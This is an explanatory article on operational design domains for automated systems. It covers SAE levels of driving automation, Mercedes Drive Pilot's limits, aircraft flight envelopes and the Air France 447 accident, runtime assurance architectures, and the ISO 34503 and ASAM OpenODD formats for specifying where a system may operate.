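# Operational design domains as specifications of where an AI system may operate

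## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions that engineers design an automated system to handle, such as particular roads, weather, light, speeds and traffic. The term comes from automated driving, but engineers in aviation, shipping, rail and machine learning have since borrowed it because they face the same problem. A system that works well in some conditions can fail badly in others, so a claim that it is safe means little without the conditions it applies to.

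The limits on Drive Pilot, an automated driving system that Mercedes-Benz sold for two of its luxury cars, are an example of such a statement. California DMV (2023), the state's vehicle licensing authority, approved the system in June 2023 for use on designated highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. The approval excluded city and county streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. Mercedes-Benz's *DRIVE PILOT First Responder Interaction Plan* lists more conditions. The road must have at least two lanes in each direction, a barrier or enough space between the two directions, and no traffic lights or intersections, and traffic must be moderate to heavy. The system is also unavailable in low temperatures. When all of these conditions were met, the driver could stop watching the road.

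The maker of such a system claims that the risk of harm is acceptably low whenever conditions are within the domain, and claims nothing about conditions outside it. Drive Pilot might have coped with a quiet city street, but nobody had committed to showing whether it could.

### The SAE definition and the levels of automation

The usual definition of an ODD comes from J3016, a standard published by SAE International, an association of engineers. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which" a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include, but are not limited to, environment, geography, time of day, and features that the road or traffic must have or lack. ISO, the international standards body, publishes a technically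 equivalent text.

The first edition of J3016, from January 2014, used the term "driving mode" instead, for types of driving such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. The ODD entered the standard in September 2016 with SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), which still counted driving modes as part of a domain. The present wording dates from the June 2018 edition, according to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary. By 2021 SAE International was advising against "driving mode" for this purpose because it leaves out many of the conditions that make up a domain, such as whether a traffic jam occurs by day or by night, on dry asphalt or on ice.

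Each feature has exactly one ODD, which can include many variables, and every variable must meet its criterion at the same time. Drive Pilot is outside its ODD at 35 miles per hour on an approved highway at midnight, even though the road and speed meet their criteria. A car can have several ODDs because it can have several features, such as cruise control for open freeways and automated parking for one garage.

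J3016 is better known for its levels of driving automation, which run from 0 (none) to 5. To understand the ODD, it is enough to know who drives and who is the fallback, meaning who responds when the system breaks down or leaves its domain.

| Level | Who drives | Who is the fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The driver, while the system handles steering, speed or both | The driver | Limited |
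| 3 | The system | A user who must be ready to respond | Limited |
| 4 | The system | The system | Limited |
| 5 | The system | The system | Unlimited |

SAE International uses the term automated driving system (ADS) only for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, which was Drive Pilot's level, the ADS issues a transition demand (J3016 calls this a "request to intervene") and a human takes over. At Level 4, the ADS must be able to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, without human help.

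At Level 5, an "unlimited" operational design domain covers all roads and conditions, within the system's region of the world, in which a typically skilled person could reasonably drive an ordinary car. The system may still be unable to drive in white-out snow, on flooded roads or on glare ice. Its designers add no restrictions on weather, place or time of day beyond the limits of human ability.

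A system at a lower level can be harder to build than one at a higher level. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on a fixed course behind physical barriers. A Level 3 car on an open road in bad weather is much harder to build, entirely because of its domain. SAE International also treats the level as a statement of design intent, which no complete set of tests could verify. A feature designed for Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 because it meets one road that it cannot handle. The ODD likewise records the conditions the designers meant the system to handle, and showing that the system does handle them requires separate evidence.

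### The domain, the city and the moment

Three related terms are easy to confuse with the ODD. For example, a robotaxi's makers might design it for the mapped streets of one city, in dry weather or light rain, but cloudbursts flood that city's underpasses a few times a year.

The widest term is the operational domain (OD). Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, defines it as the attributes of the physical surroundings in which vehicles travel: terrain, infrastructure, weather, traffic. An attribute here is a single condition with its possible values. If the attributes have value sets *D*₁ to *Dₙ*, the OD is the set of all their combinations:

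OD = *D*₁ × *D*₂ × … × *Dₙ*

His small example has three attributes: road type (motorway, regional or rural), the presence of pedestrians (true or false), and speed. The ODD is the part of this space in which one particular system is designed to operate safely. In the example, the ODD is motorways without pedestrians, at speeds up to 60 km/h. The robotaxi's OD includes blizzards and mountain passes that the vehicle will never encounter.

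Shakeri also separates the ODD from its specification. The ODD is a region that may contain infinitely many combinations of values, while the specification is the finite list of statements that defines the region. His own example shows how the two can differ. His English description allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h, but his formula requires speeds *less than* 60, so it excludes a car travelling at exactly 60. He also objects that standards such as ISO 34503 call their lists an "ODD taxonomy" when the lists describe the OD. He is right to distinguish them, because a list of weather attributes can apply to every vehicle, whereas the ODD changes when a vehicle's sensor is replaced with a different one.

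The target operational domain (TOD) describes the place where a system is deployed. BSI (2023), drawing on ISO 34503, defines it as the real-world conditions that an automated driving system may experience during its deployment, and notes that some of them may lie outside the ODD. The robotaxi's TOD covers all the conditions it may meet in its city, including floods but not snow if it never snows there. The flooded underpass is in the TOD but outside the ODD, so the operator needs a plan for it. The operator could suspend the service when forecasters expect a cloudburst, make sure that the car detects standing water and stops, or pay for a redesign.

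The last term is the current operational domain (COD), the conditions the system is in at a given moment. For the robotaxi, these might be a particular street, rain of a particular intensity, and two centimetres of water ahead. Shakeri represents the COD as a single point in the space, and the question while the car is running is whether that point lies inside the ODD.

Sources use these terms inconsistently. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy of automated mobility, lists both "current operational domain" and "target operational domain" as synonyms of ODD. Treating them as synonyms loses a useful distinction. If the TOD and the ODD were the same thing, the robotaxi could never be outside its ODD anywhere in the city, even in the flooded street.

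Aviation texts use "operational domain" (OD) more narrowly than Shakeri does, to mean all the foreseeable operating conditions of one whole product, such as an aircraft. Engineers then allocate an ODD from the OD to each subsystem. For example, an aircraft that flies by day and by night might carry a camera-based landing aid with a daytime ODD, so another part of the aircraft would have to cover night conditions. Aircraft engineers thus divide up the conditions the product must handle, whereas car engineers select the conditions the vehicle can handle from all those in the world.

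### Four uses for one description

Designers are the first to need the ODD, which is a requirement for them. They are responsible for everything inside its boundary, including conditions it implies but doesn't list. If the robotaxi's domain includes light rain, it also includes reflections on wet asphalt and pedestrians with umbrellas over their faces.

The same description sets the scope of testing. Testers have to gather evidence about how the system performs in light rain, but they don't need to test it in snow.

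SAE International expects all Level 3 and Level 4 features to monitor and enforce their ODD limits while engaged, and to prevent engagement outside them. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver decides whether conditions are suitable. Drive Pilot followed the stricter rule; according to Mercedes-Benz, drivers could not switch it on outside its ODD.

Users and regulators can also learn a system's limits from its ODD. The California DMV requires a manufacturer to identify the ODD before deploying a vehicle, and to describe common conditions in which the vehicle could not operate. Mercedes-Benz required owners to watch a video about Drive Pilot's capabilities before it would activate the system. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, issued a guide to describing ODDs in April 2020. According to SAE International's *SAE best practice establishes definitions for ODD* (2020), the guide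 supplies common terms and, where applicable, measurement ranges, partly to keep users' expectations in line with what the system can do.

These uses conflict because they need different levels of precision. "Heavy rain" is clear enough for an owner's video, but an engineer programming a monitor needs a figure in millimetres per hour. Besides rain and fog, California's list excludes weather "determined to impact performance of DRIVE PILOT". That may be sensible as a catch-all, but it makes a safety claim nearly circular, because the claim becomes that the system is safe in all weather except weather in which it performs poorly. Nobody can test such a condition in advance, because nobody can tell which weather it covers until they have seen how the system performs.

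### Outside the domain, and failing inside it

SAE International distinguishes an ODD exit from a system failure. A feature designed for traffic jams exits its ODD when traffic clears, even though nothing is broken. If a radar sensor fails during a jam, that is a system failure, because the external conditions are still within the ODD. Both call for the fallback, which is perhaps why people confuse them.

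Failures inside and outside the operational design domain have different implications for the safety claim. Suppose the robotaxi hits a cyclist in light rain. That is evidence against the claim, whether a part broke or the software misjudged the distance. If the robotaxi drives into a flooded underpass, the claim about dry streets and light rain still holds. But the makers are still responsible, because a Level 4 system should not have been operating there and should have recognised the water and stopped.

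SAE International does not treat every brief change in conditions as an exit from the ODD. In one of its examples, a highway feature that needs visible lane lines crosses a short stretch where they have faded, and continues by using its map and the car in front. Later the lines disappear for longer, and the feature prompts the human to take over. The ADS determines when a change in conditions is serious enough for the fallback. This is reasonable engineering, but it leaves room for abuse, since a maker who describes the domain loosely can look back at almost any crash and find some condition that was outside it. An ODD therefore constrains a safety claim only if the maker sets its limits before the crash.

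### Capability and permission

A limit in an ODD may reflect what the system can do or only what someone allows it to do, and the written limit looks the same either way. For example, according to InsideEVs, Mercedes-Benz attributed Drive Pilot's American cap of 40 miles per hour (64 km/h) mostly to government regulation and said the technology could go faster. In Germany, the cap started at 60 km/h and later rose to 95. It went no higher, auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr* reports, because the hardware lacked the computing power even for 100 km/h. The American explanation comes from the manufacturer and deserves some caution, but the higher German cap makes it believable.

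A car that exceeds a limit of permission breaks a rule but may be no more dangerous than before, whereas exceeding a limit of capability puts it in conditions where no one has reason to trust it. Manufacturers can also set limits for commercial reasons, such as revenue or risk management. SAE International still classifies a Level 5 car as Level 5 if it is confined to the United States for legal or business reasons, because the restriction does not result from a limit of the technology.

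Narrow operating limits make a claim about a system easier to defend, but they also make the product harder to sell. Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class at the start of 2026. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, cites mounting costs and how rarely drivers could use the system, which cost them $2,500 a year on top of the hardware. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that the company is skipping Level 3 for Level 4, but Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* describes a new Level 3 version for speeds up to 130 km/h, with no date.

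### The safety case

Engineers in safety-critical industries often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The ODD supplies those conditions. The robotaxi's safety case would start from the claim that the service is acceptably safe in this city, then break it into smaller claims that evidence can support: the car drives safely on the mapped streets in dry weather and light rain, it detects when the rain gets too heavy or water covers the road, and it then reaches a safe stop.

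All three parts depend on the ODD. A million kilometres driven in sunshine is evidence for the first part only in sunshine, and is not evidence for the other two. The argument also needs a premise about the TOD, since a car that stops safely in every cloudburst may still be a hazard if cloudbursts are common and it stops in an underpass.

### Beyond the road

The same reasoning applies beyond cars, which is why other fields have adopted the term. In aviation, engineers apply it to the ML constituent, the part of a system that contains a machine-learning model and its associated processing. For autonomous ships, the conditions include sea state, visibility and traffic in the channel; for driverless trains, they include the track, the signalling and whether people can get onto the line. In machine learning more generally, the domain may also describe the input itself, such as the brightness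 or blur of an image. These properties are harder to list than rain or road type, which a driver could name, because a model may be sensitive to some that no one thought to write down.

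## Aircraft operating limits and flight envelope protection

Aircraft engineers were making safety claims with stated limits long before anyone used the term ODD. An airliner has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres in which its makers have shown that it flies safely, and the crew may not deliberately fly outside it. Engineers know how to set these limits and how much margin to leave around them, and in many aircraft the controls enforce them. Much of this is harder to do for a system that contains machine learning.

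### Speed and load factor

The two central variables are airspeed and load factor, which is the lift on an aircraft divided by its weight. Load factor is 1 g in steady level flight and rises when the pilot pulls up or turns steeply. Engineers plot it against airspeed on a V-n diagram. EASA's *CS 25.331 Symmetric manoeuvring conditions* belongs to CS-25, the European Union aviation safety agency's code for large aeroplanes. This part of the code requires the structure to be strong enough at every combination of speed and load factor on or inside the diagram's boundary.

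The top edge of the diagram is the highest load factor that the structure must bear in a manoeuvre. It depends on the aircraft's weight and is at least 2.5 g. The bottom edge is −1 g or lower, up to the design cruising speed. The right edge is the design dive speed. The left edge is a curve because at low speed the wing stalls (the airflow separates from it and it loses lift) before it can produce much load.

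The most lift a wing can produce grows with the square of its speed. To carry *n* times the aircraft's weight, it therefore needs √*n* times the speed:

stall speed at *n* g = stall speed at 1 g × √*n*

An aircraft that stalls at 120 knots in level flight stalls at 120 × √2.5 ≈ 190 knots in a 2.5 g manoeuvre. In level flight at 150 knots, it is 30 knots above its stall speed, but its wing can produce only (150/120)² ≈ 1.56 g at that speed, so it will stall if the pilot pulls harder.

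The aircraft's minimum permitted speed depends on its load factor, so the boundary has to be a curve rather than a pair of separate limits. Limits of at least 120 knots and at most 2.5 g, for example, would allow 150 knots at 2.5 g, which the aircraft cannot fly. Raising the minimum to 190 knots would be safe but would prevent the aircraft from slowing down to land. Similarly, a robotaxi's safe speed depends on how wet the road is.

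An aircraft can be at a permitted point on the diagram and still be in danger because of the pilot's control inputs over the previous few seconds. Below 190 knots, the wing in the example stalls before it reaches 2.5 g, so a single hard pull cannot overload it. But EASA's *CS 25.1581 General*, which covers flight manuals, calls for a warning that rapid, large, alternating control inputs may break the structure at any speed.

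### Margins for load and speed

An aircraft's limit load is the highest load that engineers expect it to meet in service. EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* requires the structure to carry this load without harmful permanent deformation. The structure must also carry 1.5 times the limit load, called the ultimate load, for at least three seconds without failing. A wing with a limit load factor of 2.5 g must therefore survive the loads of roughly a 3.75 g manoeuvre, though it may be permanently bent. Crews may never use this extra margin, which is reserved for conditions the engineers did not foresee.

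When engineers measure loads in flight to check their calculations, the test conditions generally need not exceed about 80 per cent of limit load, and the engineers extrapolate from there. They can do this because they know from aerodynamics how load varies with speed, weight and altitude, and because they can detect a bad calculation by comparing it with the measurements. If the calculation underpredicts the loads, EASA tells the manufacturer to look for the faulty part of the analysis instead of applying a blanket correction. For a new kind of structure, engineers typically also run strength tests up to ultimate load.

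The speed margin is the gap between design cruising speed and design dive speed. A manufacturer can set the cruising speed at no more than 80 per cent of the dive speed, or justify a smaller gap by calculation. In that calculation, the aircraft tips from cruising speed onto a path 7.5 degrees below its original one, stays there for 20 seconds and pulls out at 1.5 g. The gap must be at least as large as the speed gained, and must also allow for gusts, jet streams, instrument errors and differences between airframes. At altitudes where Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) sets the limit, the gap must be at least 0.07 Mach, or 0.05 with further analysis. The American rule, eCFR's *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds*, has the same figures.

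Pilots work to a separate limit, the maximum operating speed. Under EASA's *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations*, it can be no higher than the design cruising speed, and crews may not deliberately exceed it. According to AOPA, an American association of pilots, jets have a "maximum operating" speed rather than a "never exceed" speed because the effects of shock waves on the wing build up gradually. A pilot who accidentally goes a few hundredths of a Mach over the limit therefore has time to slow down. The aircraft still has its control margins, although its handling becomes a little less predictable.

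The European rules also let the manufacturer of an aircraft with automatic high-speed protection assume that the protection is working when calculating the speed gained in a dive. If the protection fails, part of the justification for the speed limit no longer holds. EASA therefore lets the manufacturer set a lower maximum operating speed for use after such a failure, provided that the failure is rare, the aircraft alerts the pilots to it and the flight manual includes an instruction to slow down. The failure then changes the aircraft's operating limits, whereas SAE International treats a broken radar in a car as a failure inside an unchanged domain.

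### From test evidence to the flight manual

The flight manual lists the extremes of altitude, temperature, wind and runway slope in which the crew may operate. EASA sets each limit at the most extreme value for which the manufacturer has shown compliance.

Manufacturers must write limitations as orders, but not every test result becomes a limitation. A strong crosswind in which test pilots landed the aircraft goes in the limitations section if the manufacturer considers it limiting. If the pilots had control to spare, the manual may give the figure elsewhere as information. EASA requires stricter wording for tailwinds. A manual may state that the aircraft can land with a tailwind of more than 10 knots, but it must add that this is not an operational approval to do so. The manual thus separates capability from permission in writing, which Drive Pilot's 40 mph cap did not do.

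An icing limitation on some aircraft closely resembles an ODD exit. These aircraft are approved for ordinary icing but not for all of the severe icing conditions that CS-25 defines separately. Their crews may not deliberately fly into the unapproved conditions, and if they encounter them anyway, they must leave all icing conditions.

### Envelope protection and its degraded modes

A limit in a manual works only if pilots obey it. Fly-by-wire controls let a manufacturer build some of the limits into the aircraft. In an Airbus A330, the pilot's side-stick sends electrical signals to computers, which use formulas called control laws to calculate how far to move the control surfaces. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes how these laws work and what happened when one aircraft lost the law that gives the most protection.

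Under normal law, the computers keep the aircraft from exceeding limits on pitch angle, bank angle, load factor, speed, and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Pulling the stick back commands a load factor rather than a position of the tail surfaces, so the computers can stop short of a limit whatever the pilot does. Even with the stick held fully back, the angle of attack stays below the angle at which the wing stalls. If there is too little thrust to hold altitude, the aircraft descends without stalling.

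When the computers detect certain faults, they switch to a law with fewer protections:

| Control law | Pitch command | Roll command | Defence against a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor | Rate of roll | Limit on angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | Load factor | Rate of roll | Warning only |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor | Surfaces directly | Warning only |
| Direct | Surfaces directly | Surfaces directly | Warning only |

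A pilot who has relied on normal law for years may suddenly have an aircraft that can stall.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330, flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, went from normal to alternate law over the Atlantic. It crashed less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The trouble began with the Pitot probes, small tubes that measure the pressure of oncoming air so the computers can work out the airspeed. BEA concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked them.

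A blocked probe can produce a very wrong airspeed reading. In BEA's worked illustration, the indicated speed of an A330 cruising at Mach 0.8 falls to Mach 0.3, or from 272 knots to 97. To guard against this, the computers compare three readings and normally use the middle one. If one reading strays too far from the others, they discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree too much, the computers reject both and switch to alternate 2 law. They also switch if the agreed speed drops by more than 30 knots in one second. This works well against a single faulty probe but helps little when ice blocks several probes in the same cloud.

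Air France Flight 447 was still inside its flight envelope when its speed readings became unreliable. Its computers could no longer determine where in the envelope it was, so they disconnected the autopilot and dropped the angle-of-attack protection. The two copilots then destabilised the flight path with inappropriate control inputs, did not connect the bad speed readings with the right procedure, and never diagnosed the stall. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and the pilots did not mention it.

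The stall warning also had a weakness. When all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stops. This prevents false alarms, since the sensors need a proper airflow to work reliably. But it also means that the warning can stop in a very deep stall and start again when the pilot correctly lowers the nose and the speed rises.

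The blocked probes were only part of the cause. Such blockages generally clear within a minute or two, and losing a protection does not by itself stall an aircraft. But the loss removed the one barrier that would have prevented a stall whatever the copilots did with the stick, and it did so while they were confused.

The airspeed probes also had their own operating domain, and BEA notes that ice crystals can create conditions beyond those for which the probes were qualified and robust. The aircraft could therefore legally and routinely fly where its airspeed sensors might not work. Engineers are supposed to catch such gaps when they divide an aircraft's operating conditions among its subsystems. AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France had recognised the probes' deficiencies and had begun replacing them two days before the accident. EASA had already analysed earlier icing events and decided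 not to make the replacement mandatory.

### Runtime assurance and the moment to switch

Normal law can enforce limits because engineers can verify its software, but they cannot verify some newer controllers, such as neural networks. Runtime assurance makes it possible to use such a controller by letting it fly the aircraft, monitoring what happens, and keeping a simpler controller ready to take over.

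The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), originated about twenty years earlier. It runs an unverified complex controller alongside a verified safety controller, and a verified decision module switches between them (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). The Boeing 777 has carried passengers for decades with a related arrangement. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it runs a second controller based on the control laws of the older and simpler 747, and this controller keeps the aircraft within the 747's envelope. The industry standard ASTM F3269 sets out runtime assurance for aircraft systems with complex functions.

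Deciding when to switch to the backup is the hard part. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees at 200 metres per second, so that it loses 100 metres of height every second. A 5 g pull-up uses about 135 metres. If the jet first needs a second to roll upright, the recovery takes about 235 metres in all. At 200 metres above flat ground, the backup can no longer prevent a crash, even though the jet is undamaged and in clear air.

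A monitor that waits for the aircraft to reach an unsafe state acts too late, so engineers need to know the recoverable region, the set of states from which a backup safety controller can keep the system safe. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a test for staying inside this region. At every control step, the decision module computes whether the system would stay safe if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller ran from then on. If so, the complex controller keeps control. Otherwise, the safety controller takes over immediately.

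This provably works because the system starts in the recoverable region, and each step either ends in that region or begins with a handover while the system is still in it, so the safety controller can always recover the system. But the proof assumes that the prediction is right and that the safety controller and decision module run correctly in every cycle. If an operating system fault crashes either of them, the guarantee no longer holds.

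Computing the region exactly is often too slow or too difficult, so engineers approximate it. The backup takes over when nothing is wrong if the approximation is too small, and too late if it is too large. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares several methods that trade computing time during operation against caution. Some use formulas or regions that engineers prepare beforehand, and others construct a proof while the system runs.

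A system can also do without a verified backup. It can calculate safe escape paths as it runs, keep the most recent one that passed the check, and revert to it at any time. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that a scheme of this kind is safe without inspecting the inside of either controller. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s occasionally issued unsafe commands, and the runtime checks kept the aircraft from colliding.

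Real F-16s carry an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began to field in 2014. The system continuously predicts the path of an automatic recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the recovery would soon come too close to the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g, and then returns control. The unverified controller here is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

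The Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots, including one who had passed out during a hard turn. These saves are good evidence that the system is useful, but a count of them leaves out the crashes it failed to prevent and the times it intervened needlessly. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and would soon switch off a system that pulled up at every low pass, so the designers made this one wait until almost the last moment. Waiting that long was feasible because whether an aircraft will hit the ground depends on its position, velocity, performance and the terrain height, all of which it can measure or look up.

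### How far the comparison goes

A camera system that detects pedestrians has no short list of limiting conditions like an aircraft's. Its performance may depend on rain, low sun, dirt on the lens, the colour of a coat against a wall, or a pushchair that hides someone's legs. Engineers can measure rainfall, but they have no instrument for measuring how unusual a pedestrian looks, and they may not know that this matters until the system fails to detect someone.

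The camera's designers also lack a theory that would let them extrapolate. An aircraft engineer can infer a good deal about loads at 100 per cent of the limit from loads measured at 80 per cent. The camera's designers can infer much less from good detection in moderate rain about how the camera will perform in heavy rain with headlights on wet asphalt. Engineers can also apply one and a half times the limit load to a wing to establish a margin, but there is no comparable scale for how unusual a street scene is.

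Runtime assurance carries over better, but only partly. A car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in 40 metres, and a monitor can calculate this as easily as an aircraft calculates a pull-up. But the monitor also has to detect a pedestrian 45 metres ahead. If it relies on the same camera system whose reliability is in doubt, it won't trigger the switch when the cameras miss the pedestrian.

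Running several copies of the camera software would not solve this. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex idea to perception, notes that conventional redundancy remains vulnerable to the correlated faults and design faults common in learned components. Flight 447's probes had the same problem, since comparing them could exclude one bad reading but did not help when a cloud affected several probes. Different algorithms or different kinds of sensor are less likely to fail together. Detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs are another option, but there must also be evidence that they flag the right ones.

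Some aircraft limits are harder to measure or test than the V-n diagram suggests. EASA defines icing conditions in flight as an air temperature of 10 degrees Celsius or below with "visible moisture in any form", so pilots identify them partly by looking out of the window. EASA also accepts that manufacturers need not flight-test some gust loads, because they cannot produce a gust of the right strength on demand. In these cases an aircraft's limits resemble those of a camera system. Flight 447 is another example. Ice crystals blocked its probes, and the crew had no instrument to measure the crystal concentration, which determined whether the probes would work.

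## Lists of conditions, machine-readable formats and logical checks

An aircraft engineer can plot the most important flight limits using two variables, speed and load factor. An automated car's domain involves many more conditions, and manufacturers, testers and regulators all need to mean the same thing by each one, so standards bodies have drawn up shared lists. Engineers have also developed languages for selecting conditions from such a list and setting limits on them, so that software can check whether a given situation is inside the domain.

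### The ISO 34503 taxonomy

ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, 2023) is the main international list. It applies mainly to Level 3 and Level 4 systems and arranges its attributes in a taxonomy with three main branches. The last column of the table below gives a possible entry for the robotaxi.

| Branch | What it covers | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Zones, drivable area (lanes, signs, edges, surface), junctions, bridges and other structures, roadworks | Lanes at least 2.7 m wide |
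| Environmental conditions | Temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light, data connections | Rainfall below 2.5 mm/h |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users and the vehicle itself | Own speed up to 40 km/h |

Scenery means anything with a fixed location, so it includes traffic lights and drawbridges even though they change state.

Whoever writes a description can choose how far down the tree to go. Under *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft that ISO circulated for comment, choosing an attribute also includes all the predefined sub-attributes below it. If the robotaxi's makers write only "rainfall", the domain includes cloudbursts. To limit it to light rain, they have to go one level down and give a value, which in the draft's example is less than 2.5 millimetres per hour.

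A limit on one attribute can depend on another. In one of the draft's examples, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. A limit can also include a duration, such as heavy rain for up to two minutes. Authors may add attributes that the list lacks if they put them in the right place in the tree, justify the placement and supply an objective measurement. Under the draft, they are also to define attributes so that the vehicle can monitor them. But ISO 34503 sets no requirements for this monitoring and contains no basic test procedures.

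The ISO list developed from a British one, PAS 1883, which BSI first published as *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). BSI (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to using the ISO standard, adding examples and removing the material that the standard replaced. According to BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the guide adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users and explains how to describe wind and rainfall across space and time.

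A rainfall limit in millimetres per hour is ambiguous without a measuring period. If rain falls at 24 mm/h for five minutes and then stops, the total for that hour is 2 mm. The hourly average is below the robotaxi's limit of 2.5 mm/h, but for those five minutes the car drives in rain almost ten times as heavy as the limit allows.

### Permissive and restrictive descriptions

No description mentions every condition. Suppose the robotaxi's makers list its streets, daylight and light rain, but forget standing water. A flooded underpass is then inside the domain if the description is permissive, meaning that it allows everything it does not exclude, and outside if the description is restrictive, meaning that it allows only what it includes.

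ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, writes standards for automotive development and testing. The concept paper for its OpenODD format illustrates the difference between permissive and restrictive modes with a blank description, which allows every condition in the taxonomy in permissive mode and none in restrictive mode. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that OpenODD lets an author set the mode for the whole description or for a single attribute.

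The choice determines what happens when someone forgets to list a condition. In a permissive description, the omission extends the domain and the safety claim to situations in which nobody has tested the system. In a restrictive description, it makes the service less available until someone adds the condition. Shakeri adopts the permissive reading as a basic assumption in his formal model. His example of a system for motorways without pedestrians does not mention weather, so on that reading the system may drive in a blizzard.

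ASAM recommends considering the restrictive mode for the description as a whole, though it accepts that the permissive mode can be useful for wide domains. It also recommends setting numerical limits in either mode. A permissive description that omits lane width would allow lanes 1.5 metres wide, which are too narrow for an ordinary car.

A condition may also be missing from the taxonomy itself, for example if the taxonomy has no attribute for soap foam on the road.

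| Condition | Permissive description | Restrictive description |
|---|---|---|
| In the taxonomy, but the description omits it | Inside | Outside |
| Missing from the taxonomy | Unclear | Outside |

The concept paper takes its argument for the bottom row from a 2020 study by Catapult, a British research organisation. A system is unlikely to have been "specifically designed to function" in conditions its designers did not foresee, so those conditions are outside the ODD under SAE International's definition. However, the car's monitor has no variable for foam, so a foam-covered street that meets every listed condition still passes the check in either mode.

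### ASAM OpenODD

ASAM (2025) released OpenODD 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025, which was still the current version in April 2026. Its contributors include Volkswagen, Bosch and Britain's Met Office. The standard consists of a data model, which defines the parts of a description and how they fit together, and instructions for writing descriptions in several formats. The main parts are a taxonomy and a set of rules. Each rule includes or excludes certain conditions, and authors can combine the rules.

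The data model is independent of any file format. An engineer can write a description in YAML, a text format that uses indentation to show structure, and convert it into a spreadsheet for a regulator. Testers can also use OpenSCENARIO DSL, ASAM's language for test scenarios, to write both the domain and the tests.

OpenODD can also describe a target operational domain, so software can compare a vehicle with the place where someone wants to use it. The concept paper works through an example:

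| Condition | City | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | Low to high | Low or medium |
| Road users | All except lorries | All except cyclists |
| Weather | Sun, rain, fog, snow | Sun, rain |
| Speed | Up to 60 km/h | Up to 50 km/h |

ASAM concludes that the vehicle may not drive itself in this city, because it cannot handle dense traffic, cyclists, fog or snow. ISO is more flexible and calls for measures to reduce the risk where a place has conditions outside the ODD.

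ASAM does not count the different speeds in the table as another mismatch, because it takes the city's figure to be the speed of other traffic and the vehicle's figure to be its own top speed. A car that can only reach 50 km/h may still cope with traffic moving at 60. But both figures appear under the same attribute, "speed", in the traffic branch. If the vehicle's figure had meant the fastest traffic the vehicle could handle, the mismatch would have been real and dangerous. Software cannot determine which meaning is right unless the author has defined it.

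### Structured English, set notation and typed templates

Irvine, Schwalb and colleagues published another notation in 2021, a two-part language intended to let regulators and computers read the same description. Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* describes the first part as structured English, with statements that include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another. The second part has formal operators that add situations to a domain or remove them, and ways to express uncertainty and acceptable risk.

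*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) describes the second part's semantics as based on SQL, the standard language for searching databases. ASAM's concept paper explains a similar idea for one of its draft notations. If a table had a row for every possible situation, the domain description would be a search of that table, and the matching rows would be the ODD. For example, "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain" would select all the motorway rows without rain.

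Shakeri's contribution is to give such a description a precise mathematical meaning. Each basic statement compares one attribute with one value, and a specification combines statements using "not" and "and". It is either true or false of the current operational domain (COD). He leaves conditional rules for future work, but "not" and "and" are already enough to express them. The draft ISO standard's speed rule, for example, becomes

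(speed ≤ 70) ∧ ¬(rain ∧ speed > 40)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A car travelling at 50 km/h in the rain satisfies the first part but not the second, so it is outside the domain. The two-minute limit on heavy rain is harder to express because the COD records only the present moment. The author would need another attribute, such as the number of minutes for which heavy rain has been falling.

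In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) focus on preventing mistakes while a description is being written. They use Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files, to turn the ISO taxonomy into templates that limit what an author can enter. In their example, a lane's width must be between 2.7 and 3.2, its direction of travel must be right-hand or left-hand, and its speed limit must be between 0 and 30. When they enter a speed limit of 31, Pkl rejects the description and identifies the rule it breaks.

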